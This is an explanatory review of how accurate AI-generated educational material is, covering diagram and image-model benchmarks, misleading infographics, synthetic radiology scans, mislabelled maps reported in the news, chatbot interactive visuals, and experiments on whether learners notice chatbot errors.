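Croteau and Heffernan asked the models for their reasoning steps but scored only the final answers. GPT-5.5's 87% is therefore the share of its final answers that were correct, not the share of its explanations. They point out that a tutoring system also has to tie its hints to parts of the diagram, respond to the pupil's reasoning and avoid giving away too much of the solution, but they did not measure any of these.

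### Do the gains carry over to school?

The strongest models can now almost certainly do the algebra in a school course. GPT-5.5 got 97% on two American contests for strong high-school students, and a model that can write a nearly perfect olympiad proof is unlikely to use the false division rule in the example above. The 30% of algebra hints that failed checks in 2023 is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate of current models.

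Models that do well on hard problems can do worse on problems people find easier. The Kangaroo contest in the earlier table consists of picture puzzles, mainly for middle-school pupils, and people find it much easier than the contests marked on final answers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower on it than on those contests, and GPT-5.5 scored 95%, slightly less than its 97% on the two harder contests. Dekoninck and colleagues found that models often fail when a problem requires reasoning directly about the image, perhaps because they turn it into words first. Drawing a diagram is a separate skill from reading one and has its own tests.

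Explaining mathematics is also a separate skill from solving it, since a proof that skips three routine steps can earn full marks from an expert and still be useless to a 13-year-old. In an informal trial, the MathArena team gave four AI agents 48 hours and $500 each to write a blog post about mathematics. GPT-6 Astra and a Sol model wrote technically strong posts that a general audience couldn't follow, while Claude Opus wrote the only one that the reviewers found both relevant and insightful. Four posts are too few to rank the models, but the trial suggests that a model can be excellent at mathematics and still write explanations that its readers can't follow.

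The gains may also be slow to reach pupils with free accounts, who may still get justifications for wrong answers long after the best models have mostly stopped producing them. On the September edition of BrokenArXiv, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 27%, compared with 83% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

A direct test would repeat the 2023 check of algebra hints with the chatbots that pupils use now. Teachers would mark every step of the explanations, and some questions would contain a pupil's mistake. The test could measure how often the steps are wrong, but not how much wrong steps harm the pupils who read them.

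## Diagrams in controlled tests

To draw a labelled diagram of the heart, a chatbot can send the request to an image model, which produces the whole picture as pixels, including the lettering. Alternatively, the language model can write a short program that draws the shapes and labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *SciDiagBench* that code produces structured, editable diagrams but often can't make complex content look good. The two methods also tend to produce different errors.

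An image model draws letters as shapes, so it can misspell "aorta" as "arota". It can also put a correctly spelt label on the wrong vessel. In a code-drawn diagram, a font prints each label exactly as it is written in the program, so misspellings are rare. But the program must also specify where each part goes, and it can place parts wrongly. Textbooks draw the heart as if the person were facing the reader, so the left ventricle is on the right of the page. A program that puts "left ventricle" on the left, or connects the aorta to the right ventricle, produces a false diagram even if every label is spelt correctly.

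### Four ways to score a diagram

The simplest measures check only the diagram's labels, which text-recognition software reads from the picture. The label exact-match rate is the share of required labels that the software finds letter for letter. The character error rate is the number of single-character changes needed to correct the labels, divided by the number of characters they should contain. A broader measure, the checklist score, is the share of yes-or-no requirements that the diagram meets, such as "the aorta leaves the left ventricle". Testers can also use software to convert the picture into a graph, which lists the parts and the connections between them, and compare it with a correct graph.

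Suppose a heart diagram has to label the four chambers and the aorta, and show three connections: each atrium to its ventricle, and the left ventricle to the aorta. Suppose also that the pixel-drawn diagram has one misspelling, "arota", and the code-drawn one connects the aorta to the right ventricle. The checklist has six items, one for each of the five labels and one for the position of the aorta.

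| Measure | Pixel-drawn, "arota" | Code-drawn, aorta on the wrong ventricle |
|---|---|---|
| Label exact-match rate | 80% (4/5) | 100% |
| Character error rate | 3.5% (2/57) | 0% |
| Checklist score | 83% (5/6) | 83% (5/6) |
| Correct connections | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The label measures do not detect the more serious mistake, which is showing the aorta leaving the right ventricle. A pupil may well recognise "arota" as a misspelling, but one who accepts the wrong connection will misunderstand the circulation. The checklist score gives the two mistakes equal weight, and only the comparison of connections ranks the pixel-drawn diagram first.

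A single overall mark would be less reliable than any of these. Wang and colleagues point out that factual and logical errors are less obvious than layout, so a model grader may give a good-looking diagram too high a mark.

### Misspelt labels

*CAGE* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 400 school diagrams in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. Each prompt listed the labels the diagram needed. One prompt, for a diagram of the digestive system, listed nine, from mouth to rectum. Six people with experience in educational publishing or course design also rated the visual appeal of a sample of the diagrams.

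| Method | Model | Labels exactly right | Character error rate | Visual appeal (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | GPT-4o | 97.2% | 0.8% | 2.1 |
| Code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.6% | 1.4% | 2.0 |
| Commercial image model | GPT-4o image generation | 73.8% | 14.2% | 4.2 |
| Commercial image model | DALL·E 3 | 64.3% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| Commercial image model | Gemini | 59.1% | 23.6% | 3.8 |
| Open image model | Flux.1-dev | 18.7% | 59.2% | 4.1 |
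| Open image model | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 14.9% | 64.8% | 3.9 |
| Open image model | Stable Diffusion XL | 11.3% | 71.4% | 3.8 |

The gap is wider for whole diagrams. If label errors were independent, all nine labels on the digestive system would be right about 77% of the time when GPT-4o drew the diagram with code and about 6% of the time when it used its image generator. Errors probably cluster in the worst diagrams, so the true percentages are likely to be higher.

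These models were already old when the study came out in April 2026 (DALL·E 3 dates from 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024), so the figures are a poor guide to current products. The study also checked only whether each label appeared somewhere in the picture. Kukreja and colleagues describe the structure of the code-drawn diagrams as highly accurate, but they infer this from how code works, and their metrics cover only labels and appearance.

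Their own system combines the methods. A language model writes code for a plain diagram, an image model restyles it while keeping the outlines, and software then prints the labels again on top. The system got 92.4% of labels exactly right and scored 3.9 for visual appeal. A wrong connection in the original code would still appear in the restyled diagram.

A smaller test also found lettering to be a weak point. Chen (2026), in *Can AI Draw Science?*, wrote 32 tasks for scientific figures and piloted eight of them, generating two images per task with each of three systems. Chen's "text fidelity" score combines the share of required labels found with the accuracy of their spelling, and no system scored above 0.74 out of 1. SciDraw AI, a specialised platform and the best of the three, scored 0.98 on each of the other measures. But each system produced only 16 images, and Chen had not yet checked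 the automatic scores against human ratings. The pilot also left out the leading commercial image models, which Chen acknowledges can match the specialised platform on some kinds of figure.

Those leading models now spell much better. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the spelling of OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro as near-perfect on exam-style diagrams. Most of the two models' remaining errors are in what the diagrams show.

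### Textbook diagrams checked item by item

In *Knowledge Visualization* (April 2026), Zhao, Jin and colleagues present KVBench, which covers more than lettering. They took diagrams from more than 30 senior high-school textbooks in biology, chemistry, geography, history, mathematics and physics. They chose 150 concepts per subject and wrote a prompt for each in Chinese and in English, for a total of 1,800 prompts. Each diagram has a checklist, typically of four to six items, covering the objects present, their attributes, their positions and any result that the model has to work out. Each item that the picture fails to satisfy is an error. A diagram's score is the share of items it satisfies, and the overall score is the average of these shares.

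The researchers tested 14 models. The table gives six of them, with a brief textbook caption as the prompt.

| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) | 51.4% | 34.4% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| GPT-Image | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| FLUX.2-dev (open) | 40.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen-Image (open) | 20.1% | 25.7% |
| Janus-Pro (open) | 8.8% | 21.6% |

Even the best model failed almost half of the checks in Chinese, and the best in English failed 58%. A language model compiled the checklists from the textbook picture and a detailed description of it, while the image models received only the brief caption. A diagram could therefore fail a check by leaving out something the caption never mentioned, so the failure rates don't measure how much of what the diagrams showed was false. Most models did better when the researchers gave them the detailed description.

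Zhao and colleagues sorted the failures of four models into three types. The most common was missing or extra objects. Garbled text accounted for 10% to 13% of failures in two commercial models and 16% to 20% in two open ones. The third type, which the researchers consider the most serious, includes wrong connections, wrong structure and violations of basic scientific principles.

The automatic grader agreed with human experts on about 80% of checks, so small differences between models mean little. Some large differences are also suspicious. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 63% on geography in Chinese but 14% in English, and 10% on history in Chinese but 33% in English. Failed requests or grading problems might explain these gaps, but a weakness in one language can't explain both, because they run in opposite directions.

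The researchers also tried to repair the diagrams automatically. When a language model first expanded the caption into a detailed description, Qwen-Image's score in Chinese rose from 20% to 36%. Checking the finished picture against a checklist and editing the faults raised it to 48%. In English, the whole procedure added less than five points.

### Turning the picture back into a graph

A diagram can contain all the required objects and still connect them wrongly. Chen gives the example of PTEN, a protein that inhibits a molecule in a signalling pathway. Biologists draw inhibition as a line with a blunt end and activation as an arrow, so the wrong line ending reverses the meaning.

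*SciFlow-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured factual errors in diagrams of how AI systems work. The researchers took 500 figures from research papers published in 2025 and used software to convert each one into a graph of components and directed connections. Image models then drew a diagram of each system from a description. The researchers used the software to convert these diagrams into graphs too, and compared each one with the graph of the original figure. A reversed arrow counted as an error.

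Gemini 3 Pro Image reached 0.116 on this structure score, which runs from 0 to 1. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the original Nano Banana), scored 0.106, and two older image models scored below 0.02. The score for appearance and layout rose more between the two Gemini models, from 0.458 to 0.535.

A structure score of 0.116 doesn't mean that 88% of the connections were false. When the researchers had GPT-4o write code for Graphviz, a program that draws a diagram from an explicit list of connections, the resulting diagrams scored only 0.091. Graphviz doesn't lose or reverse arrows, so much of the shortfall from a perfect score must have a cause other than drawing errors. The most likely cause is that there are many valid ways to divide a system into boxes, and the measure counts only the paper's version as correct. The conversion software also makes mistakes. Its connections scored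 0.71 out of 1 against human-corrected graphs of real figures, and 0.70 on pictures by Gemini 3 Pro Image.

*MMMG*, an earlier test by Luo, Yuan and colleagues, used a similar comparison for teaching images. It has 4,456 prompts, from pre-school to PhD level. It counts the changes needed to turn the generated picture's graph into the correct one, and lowers the score of cluttered pictures. GPT-4o's image generator scored highest of 21 models, with about 50 out of 100 in the paper's abstract and 47 in its main text.

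Having people compare figures avoids the conversion problem, but it measures accuracy and appearance together. Three PhD students working with the *SciDiagBench* team compared original figures from papers with versions that GPT-5.4 planned and Gemini 3 Pro Image drew. They preferred the original in 70 of 105 pairs and the generated version in the other 35.

### An exam marked all or nothing

GenExam tests whether a whole diagram is right. It has 1,000 drawing tasks in ten subjects, mostly at college level, with prompts that average 75 words. Each diagram has about seven scoring points. In a typical chemistry task, the model has to draw a molecule, and one of the points is whether it has exactly eight carbon atoms.

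The strict score is the share of diagrams that satisfy every scoring point and get full marks for spelling, logical consistency and readability. The relaxed score gives partial credit, with 70% of the weight on the scoring points and 10% on each of the other three qualities. The two scores differ in much the same way as response-level and claim-level error rates. GPT-Image-1 had a relaxed score of 62.6% but a strict score of only 12.1%.

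Accuracy also varied by subject. Nano Banana Pro drew 98% of the diagrams correctly in history, 76% in biology, 60% in chemistry and 56% in mathematics. Its relaxed score on English geography prompts was 96.5%. The tasks differ from KVBench's, but the high geography score makes the model's 14% on KVBench's English geography prompts look even more like a fault in KVBench.

GPT-5 grades the diagrams. Wang and colleagues compared its grades with those of five experts on 250 images by GPT-Image-1. On a scale from 0 to 1, its results for the scoring points differed from the experts' by 0.10 on average. With about seven points per diagram, that is roughly two-thirds of a point, enough to change some all-or-nothing verdicts. The strict scores are therefore less precise than they look, but the differences between model generations are much larger than this error is likely to produce.

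### Successive image models on the same prompts

There is little direct evidence on whether errors in ordinary school diagrams are falling. KVBench and CAGE each provide one round of results, and neither tracks a product across versions. GenExam is the best substitute, because several generations of image models have attempted the same tasks. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) is another, and tested seven OpenAI and Google image models in October 2026.

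GenOlympiad is much harder. Its 801 prompts cover nine skills, and the researchers chose them to be difficult for the best current models. One prompt requires 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131, and another requires a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. Many of the pictures aren't diagrams, but one skill, "symbolic systems", covers circuits, molecules and sheet music.

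Each number in the table is the percentage of pictures that met every requirement. Hu and colleagues report the overall GenExam result for GPT-Image-2. The mathematics results for GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 come from a results tracker, Wizwand's *Text-to-Image on GenExam Math (Overall)* (2026), whose scores match those in the GenExam paper for the models they both list.

| Image model | Year | GenExam | GenExam, mathematics | GenOlympiad | GenOlympiad, symbolic systems |
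|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 2025 | 12.1 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 10.5 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2025 | 43.2 | 26.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 2026 | 74.6 | 50.3 | 10.2 | 17.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 2026 | – | – | 14.9 | 20.5 |
| Nano Banana | 2025 | – | – | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2025 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 23.9 | 25.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 2026 | – | 56.3 | 12.4 | 6.6 |

On GenExam, the share of OpenAI's diagrams with at least one fault fell from 88% to 57% and then to 25%. The fall is steep partly because a single error makes the whole diagram count as faulty. If a diagram has seven requirements and errors on each are independent, error rates of about 26%, 11% and 4% per requirement would produce roughly these results. That would still be a large improvement, though some of it could come from models having trained on the tasks, which are public.

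Progress is slower on GenOlympiad's new, harder prompts. GPT-Image-2.5, announced on 8 September in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), met every requirement almost three times as often as GPT-Image-1 but still failed to do so 85% of the time. GPT-Image-1.5 scored lower than GPT-Image-1 on symbolic systems, but the drop could be due to chance because each skill has only about 90 prompts.

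The newer models would probably score better on a random sample of prompts, because the researchers looked for tasks that these models fail. The scoring may also make the older models look better than they are. Software marks each object in a picture before counting or measuring it, and the researchers exclude pictures in which it can't locate the objects. This happened more often with weaker models, so their scores probably leave out some of their worst pictures. The automatic grader agreed with people on 95% of the questions it answered.

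Google's Nano Banana 2 is newer than Nano Banana Pro, but it belongs to the cheaper Flash line, as the original Nano Banana did. The GenOlympiad score rose from 5.5 for the original to 12.4 for Nano Banana 2, with no gain on symbolic systems. A user who switches from Pro to Nano Banana 2 because of the number in its name may get more errors.

#### Better pictures and more correct pictures

Image quality has improved faster than accuracy on some tests. For *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated general pictures from 1 to 10. The average rose from 5.25 for GPT-Image-1 to 7.43 for GPT-Image-1.5 and 9.10 for GPT-Image-2. The ratings give an idea of how polished the newest output looks, although the pictures weren't diagrams.

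*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) tests natural-science illustrations, which are closer to what a pupil would request. GPT-Image-2 followed instructions better than GPT-Image-1.5 (0.664 against 0.598). Its score for "semantic precision", presumably the share of the picture's content that is correct, hardly changed (0.703 against 0.693), and one of the three components of that score fell. GenExam found a much larger improvement between the same two models, possibly because its long prompts specify most of what the model has to draw. When a model has to add scientific details itself, it may get them wrong about as often as before.

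Other tests agree better with GenExam. GPT-Image-1 got 11.2 and GPT-Image-1.5 got 35.9 on the lower of the two scores in *BizGenEval* (2026), a test of commercial graphics. *SciDiagramEdit* (2026) had models edit scientific diagrams to match changes the figures' authors had made. GPT-Image-2 beat GPT-Image-1.5 by a wide margin on every measure except the two for visual appeal, where it was slightly behind. The newer model was therefore better at making the right change, but the older model's mistakes would have looked just as professional.

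The evidence therefore supports a large drop in errors when the prompt specifies what to draw, at least for the leading commercial models. The evidence is much weaker for short requests like "draw the heart", which leave the model to supply the anatomy.

### When a language model plans or draws the picture

Hu and colleagues also gave the GenOlympiad prompts to two language models, which drew each picture by writing code for a web page. GPT-6 Astra met every requirement in 40.5% of its pictures and GPT-5.6 Sol in 37.5%, compared with 23.9% for Nano Banana Pro, the highest-scoring image model. On symbolic systems, Astra scored 45.5% and Nano Banana Pro 25.6%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Astra and Sol had internet access. Their pictures scored 4.6 out of 10 for aesthetics, compared with 5.5 for GPT-Image-2.5's.

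More than half of the pictures made with code were still wrong, and the errors were often in where things were placed. Astra's score was 65% for text but 27% for spatial and three-dimensional reasoning. This fits the heart example, where the program prints the label "left ventricle" correctly but puts it on the wrong side.

There is almost no evidence of a trend for code-drawn diagrams. Astra's lead over Sol is only three points and could be chance. The CAGE results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't serve as an earlier baseline because they measure labels, which were already nearly perfect.

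Language models can also help image models. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the share of fully correct pictures rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. The gain was largest on prompts that required a calculation, where the share rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. For example, a rewritten prompt can state what number each die should show, so the image model only has to draw it. Much of the image model's difficulty must therefore have been in working out what to draw. On spatial tasks, though, the score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%.

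A cheaper rewriting model, PromptEnhancer, made almost no difference, so the benefit seems to depend on the rewriting model's knowledge. A teacher can get some of the same benefit by asking the chatbot to list the parts and connections, then checking the list before requesting the diagram. The teacher still needs to check the finished diagram, because labels can end up beside the wrong parts even when the list is correct.

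## Generated graphics inspected in use

In most controlled tests, the prompt specifies much of what the picture should contain. But a teacher might ask only for "an infographic about recycling", so the image model must supply the facts, figures and chart type. Some researchers and journalists have examined graphics from widely available products for any kind of fault, without scoring them against fixed requirements.

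### Infographics from Nano Banana Pro

*When AI Lies with Charts* (2026) examined 100 infographics on 20 themes, all generated with Google's Nano Banana Pro. A human expert and an AI model checked them for misleading elements, and 99 of them had at least one.

The list of faults came from Lo, Gupta and colleagues (2022), who examined more than 1,000 charts that people had reported as misleading and identified 74 types of problem. *MisVisFix* (2025) describes two broad groups: structural problems, such as a cut-off axis or a poor choice of colours, and problems of context, such as cherry-picked data.

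Not all of these are factual errors. Suppose an infographic shows that three towns recycle 62%, 64% and 66% of their waste. If the figures are right but the axis starts at 60%, the third bar is three times as tall as the first. This exaggerates the difference, but readers can still see the correct figures. If the model made the figures up, the infographic contains three hallucinations. If the figures are right but the 62% bar is the tallest, the bars don't match their labels. Any one of these faults would put the infographic among the 99.

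The 99% is therefore the share of infographics with at least one fault of any kind, not a factual error rate. The long list of possible faults raises that share. If each of the 74 types had a 6% chance of appearing in an infographic, independently of the others, about 99% of infographics would have at least one. Interpreting the figure also requires a comparison with infographics made by people, which might also have many of the listed faults. The collection that Lo and colleagues examined can't be used for this comparison, because it contains only charts that someone had complained about.

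The study did use that collection to compare types of fault. Design faults were about as common in the AI infographics as in the reported charts, which is a poor result if both sets of annotators were equally strict. The AI infographics also stood out for problems with the underlying data, including fabricated figures, and for contradictions within a graphic. These faults are the most likely to leave a reader believing something false.

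An image model draws a bar and its label as parts of one picture, so the two may not match. In *PaperBanana* (2026), statistical plots from an image model looked better than plots drawn by code but had more invented numbers and repeated elements. A teacher who has the data would do better to ask the chatbot to plot it with code.

### Synthetic brain scans

An image without text or numbers can also be unfit for teaching. In *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education* (2026), Reith, D'Alessandro and colleagues tested whether chatbots could produce brain scans for training doctors. They chose ten serious diagnostic errors that doctors make in children's emergencies and divided them into 22 clinical scenarios. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro (using Nano Banana Pro) each produced five scans per scenario, and eight pediatric radiologists judged all 220.

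| Product | Scans | Suitable for teaching, according to at least five of the eight specialists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 110 | 14 (12.7%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 110 | 5 (4.5%) |
| Both | 220 | 19 (8.6%) |

Reith and colleagues conclude that people should not use these products to make teaching scans, because the inaccuracies "may actively impair learning". They asked specialists to judge the images but did not measure what students learned from them.

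GPT-5's lead is less certain than the study's reported P-value of 0.031 suggests. That value means that a gap this large would arise about 3% of the time if the two products were equally good. But the usual two-sided form of Fisher's exact test, the method the study names, gives about 5% for these counts. The test also assumes that the images are independent, but GPT-5's 14 successes could have come from as few as three scenarios.

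As with the infographics, the 91% failure rate for scans is not a factual error rate, because an anatomically possible scan could fail for showing the condition too faintly to be useful. A scan also failed if only four of the eight specialists approved it. The task was much harder than drawing a school diagram, which can simplify the anatomy, because a teaching scan has to reproduce the subtle signs that doctors miss.

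Both studies tested image models from 2025. In December 2026, Meow Apps (2026), a software developer that informally compares image models, listed the newer GPT Image 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1. Repeating the two studies with these models would measure progress directly.

Studies would be easier to compare if they all used the same criteria. In *Evaluation of AI Generated Educational Illustrations* (2026), Schön, Brünner and Ebner propose a set of criteria for student theses at Graz University of Technology. A reviewer gives each picture one to three points each for how well it represents the concept, visual correctness, labelling and overall usefulness, and records the exact prompt, the date and the version of the tool. The scheme has no separate score for factual accuracy, and "visual correctness" covers distortions and impossible shapes. A reversed arrow in a water cycle diagram would presumably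 lower the score for representing the concept, where it would be hard to distinguish from an omission.

### Two maps in the news

In mid-August 2026, a pupil at Farnsley Middle School in Louisville, Kentucky, told his mother that they lived in "Venecky". The name appeared on a map of the United States in a printed agenda the school had given pupils. The map also showed "Vitoiis" for Illinois and "Sorth Cuanto" for South Carolina. The agenda's periodic table was distorted, and its phases of the moon were unreadable. Administrators told teachers to have pupils tear out pages 19 to 36. WDRB (2026), a local news station, first reported the story, and national outlets including Salon (2026) followed.

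WDRB later obtained records showing that the school had designed the agenda and the district had printed it, at a cost of more than $3,000. The district called it an "isolated incident" and said people should check material from any source, including AI tools, before giving it to pupils. The district did not confirm that anyone had used AI. The misspellings make AI use very likely, but nobody has publicly identified the tool.

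In *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use* (2026), Gizmodo tried to narrow down the answer by asking four chatbots for a labelled map of the United States. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude produced accurate maps, although Claude abbreviated the state names. Gemini's map, dated 18 August, put "Nontana" next to Montana. The periodic tables from ChatGPT, Grok and Claude also looked accurate.

The test shows that at least one major chatbot could still make this kind of mistake in August 2026. It is weak evidence about which chatbot is best, because the site describes only one map from each. The result may also depend on which of Google's image models drew the map, since the cheaper ones make more errors. Gizmodo suggests that someone at the school may instead have made the agenda with graphics from an older image generator, dating from a time when such mistakes were much more common.

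The second map appeared a few weeks earlier, in a US State Department official's presentation at an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro on 26 July 2026. It showed Africa with six countries labelled. Emily Bass, an expert on AIDS policy, published pictures of it in *The US State Department Redraws the Map of Africa*, and Reuters' *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference* (2026) brought it to a wider audience on 30 July.

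The headline refers to the six labelled countries. The map placed Nigeria in the Sahara with no coast, Mozambique in the Horn of Africa, and Côte d'Ivoire on the wrong side of the continent. According to The Advocate, Uganda and Malawi were in roughly the right regions but had the wrong borders, and Cameroon's label wasn't connected to any country. Reuters found a watermark indicating that the image came from OpenAI's tools. The State Department told CNN that a team member had "hastily altered" the slides just before the talk (Hansler, 2026).

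A reader commenting on *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, compared the coloured areas with an atlas and suggested that they were drainage basins, the land that drains into particular lakes and rivers. The area labelled "Nigeria" roughly matches the basin of Lake Chad, and the one labelled "Uganda" has Lake Victoria in the middle. If the reader is right, the image model put country names on a map that didn't show countries. But nobody can tell how much of the mistake came from the model without the prompt and any files that the staff member supplied. The blog had also covered absurd labels from GPT-5 in August and September 2025.

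A pupil can see at once that "Venecky" is wrong, but the names on the Africa map were real, so someone who didn't already know where Malawi is would have had no reason to doubt the map. Better spelling therefore removes the easiest sign that a generated map needs checking.

These cases show that badly wrong graphics can get past the people responsible for them and reach an audience. Like the court cases with invented citations, they can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many maps schools and governments made with the same tools. Reporters are also more likely to cover an absurd mistake than a river drawn slightly out of place or a correct map.

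### Interactive visuals in chatbots

In March and April 2026, the three main chatbots became able to explain a topic with graphics that the user can change, usually by moving a slider. Some graphics appear to be prepared in advance, while others are programs that the model writes for each question.

The first version of ChatGPT's interactive visuals seems to have been prepared in advance. OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an "interactive visual module" for each of more than 70 topics, such as Ohm's law, the Pythagorean theorem and kinetic energy. OpenAI doesn't say how it built the modules, but the fixed list of topics suggests that staff could have checked each module before release.

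Claude builds each visual "from scratch" in HTML, the code used for web pages, according to Anthropic's help page *Custom visuals in chat and Cowork*. Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* gives the example of a compound-interest curve that the user can adjust. The help page warns that quality will vary and recommends a stronger model for complex visuals.

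Gemini's simulations are also custom-made, according to Google's *The Gemini app can now generate interactive simulations and models* (2026). In Google's example, the user changes the Moon's initial speed and the strength of gravity to see whether it stays in orbit. Education and workplace accounts could not use the feature when it launched in April, but Google (2026) announced it for Workspace customers in August.

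ChatGPT gained a similar ability in October, so it now offers both kinds. Spider's Web's *ChatGPT dostał nowy sposób odpowiadania. Tekst przestaje mu wystarczać* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's new "Intelligent UI" creates interactive elements to fit each question. Сизов's *ChatGPT стає набагато візуальнішим завдяки запуску нового інтерфейсу* (2026) describes a demonstration in which ChatGPT quickly produced a series of diagrams to explain how an aircraft wing generates lift. A popular but wrong explanation of lift holds that air going over the wing must speed up to meet the air from below at the back edge. A model that had learned this explanation could turn it into a convincing animation.

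A prepared module should be less likely to contain an error, because the company can test it once and correct it for everyone. But any mistake the company misses will reach every pupil who opens the module. A mistake in a visual that the model writes afresh may affect only one conversation, but nobody can check every such visual in advance. Even a correct module comes with a written explanation, which can contain errors.

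#### A wrong formula behind a slider

A wrong formula behind a slider can cause more errors than a wrong number in an ordinary diagram, because it can give a false result at every setting. The kinetic energy of a moving object is ½mv², where m is its mass and v is its speed. If a program leaves out the ½, every energy it shows will be twice the true value, although a pupil would still learn correctly that doubling the speed quadruples the energy.

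Other mistakes mislead pupils about how quantities are related. For example, a pupil might ask how $1,000 grows at 5% compound interest, and the program might calculate simple interest instead.

| Years on the slider | Correct: 1,000 × 1.05ⁿ | Program: 1,000 × (1 + 0.05n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,050 | $1,050 |
| 10 | $1,629 | $1,500 |
| 20 | $2,653 | $2,000 |
| 40 | $7,040 | $3,000 |

The program draws a straight line, so the pupil learns that savings grow by the same amount every year, when under compound interest the yearly increase gets larger. Moving the slider feels like running an experiment, but the results always agree with one another because they all come from the same formula. A teacher who checked only the first year would not find the error, because the line gives the correct total for that year.

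A simulation can mislead even when its formulas are right. A program that shows the Moon's orbit calculates the Moon's position in small time steps. The simplest method adds a little energy at each step, so an orbit that should be stable gradually spirals outwards.

#### No published accuracy tests

In their launch announcements, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report no test of how often these visuals are correct. OpenAI mentions early testing in which students said the modules helped them understand how variables relate, but students could say the same about an incorrect visual, such as the faulty interest curve.

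The closest evidence is GPT-6 Astra's GenOlympiad score for pictures drawn with web-page code. That score is a poor guide to these features because most school formulas are much simpler than the GenOlympiad prompts.

Visuals based on formulas would be fairly easy to test directly. Researchers could request the same visual many times, have software move each slider through its range, and compare the results with known values. They could report the share of visuals with any wrong result and the share of slider settings that gave wrong results. People would still need to check that the labels and the drawing matched the numbers.

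## What errors do to readers and learners

Errors may do more harm in teaching material than elsewhere, for three reasons. Learners can't easily check what they don't yet know. Later lessons build on earlier ones, so a false rule learned one week can spoil the next week's work. A diagram or worked solution may look more authoritative than a sentence, so readers may question it less. Experiments show fairly clearly that learners miss errors in subjects that are new to them. There is little evidence that the harm lasts into later lessons, and only weak evidence that pictures are especially persuasive.

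### Planted errors in a statistics tutor

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested how well learners catch a tutor's mistakes. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics, programmed to make specific factual errors about the topics learners were studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, could ask it for help as they worked through practice problems. They also had an online textbook, search engines, a button under every reply for reporting a problem, and a small cash bonus to encourage them to use the button (Stevens News, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?*, 2025). Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error.

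Participants who encountered errors also got only 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60% to 66% of the same problems for a group with an error-free chatbot. But participants solved these problems during the session, with the chatbot's false reply at hand, so the gap doesn't measure whether they would still make the same mistakes a week later. Li and colleagues do report that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and the learners' confidence in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental, which usually means the researchers didn't assign people to groups fully at random, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the effect.

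How participants checked replies helps explain why they missed so many errors. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with something they already knew. That works for an expert, but a beginner who has never heard of a standard deviation knows nothing that would contradict a false statement about it. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted it less correctly reported errors more often.

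Encountering errors lowered performance on the practice problems more among women and among people with less prior knowledge of statistics. Non-native English speakers and people who had used chatbots less were less likely to report errors. Li suggests that teachers could wait until after the first lessons on a topic to introduce chatbots, for example when students know the basics and are preparing for a test.

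Learners also seem to miss errors that nobody planted. *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024) tested an AI assistant that answered questions about a video lecture. Experts judged 97.6% of its answers factually correct. Most participants reported no wrong answers, and none pointed one out in their messages. Because the lecture was mostly new to the participants, the researchers didn't rely on these reports. This is weaker evidence than the statistics experiment, since many participants probably never saw a wrong answer.

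Complaints from learners are a poor way to count errors. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students most often mentioned invented references and facts. The researchers think this has more to do with how easy these errors are to detect than with how common they are. A subtly wrong account of how enzymes work is much harder to spot than a reference that doesn't exist.

### Students who caught most of the errors

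*Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), a small study, found the opposite of the statistics experiment. It gave 38 engineering students four physics problems with solutions by GPT-5.1, two of them wrong. The students rejected the wrong solutions in 70 of 76 judgements (92%), at rates of 94.7% for one and 89.5% for the other. They also rejected the correct solutions in 21% of judgements.

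Differences in the students' knowledge and tasks help explain the gap between 92% and 15%. The engineering students had taken, or were taking, a course in the subject. The survey asked them directly whether each solution was correct, and half of the solutions were wrong. The statistics learners were new to their topic and had a lesson to complete, so noticing an error was an extra task. The 92% is an estimate of how well informed students can spot mistakes when asked to look for them, while the 15% is closer to what happens when a person studies something new.

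Students who used AI more often tended to make fewer correct judgements (a correlation of −0.36). With 38 people and four questions, this is only tentative evidence, and it doesn't show that using AI weakens judgement, because students who find physics hard may use AI more. The score also included judgements of correct solutions, so some frequent users may have lost marks by rejecting good answers.

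Asking a chatbot the same question again does not always expose a mistake. Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each of 20 mechanics questions 100 times, and on two of them it chose the same wrong option every time. A student who takes consistency as a sign of truth would become more confident in the wrong answer.

### Fluent and friendly answers

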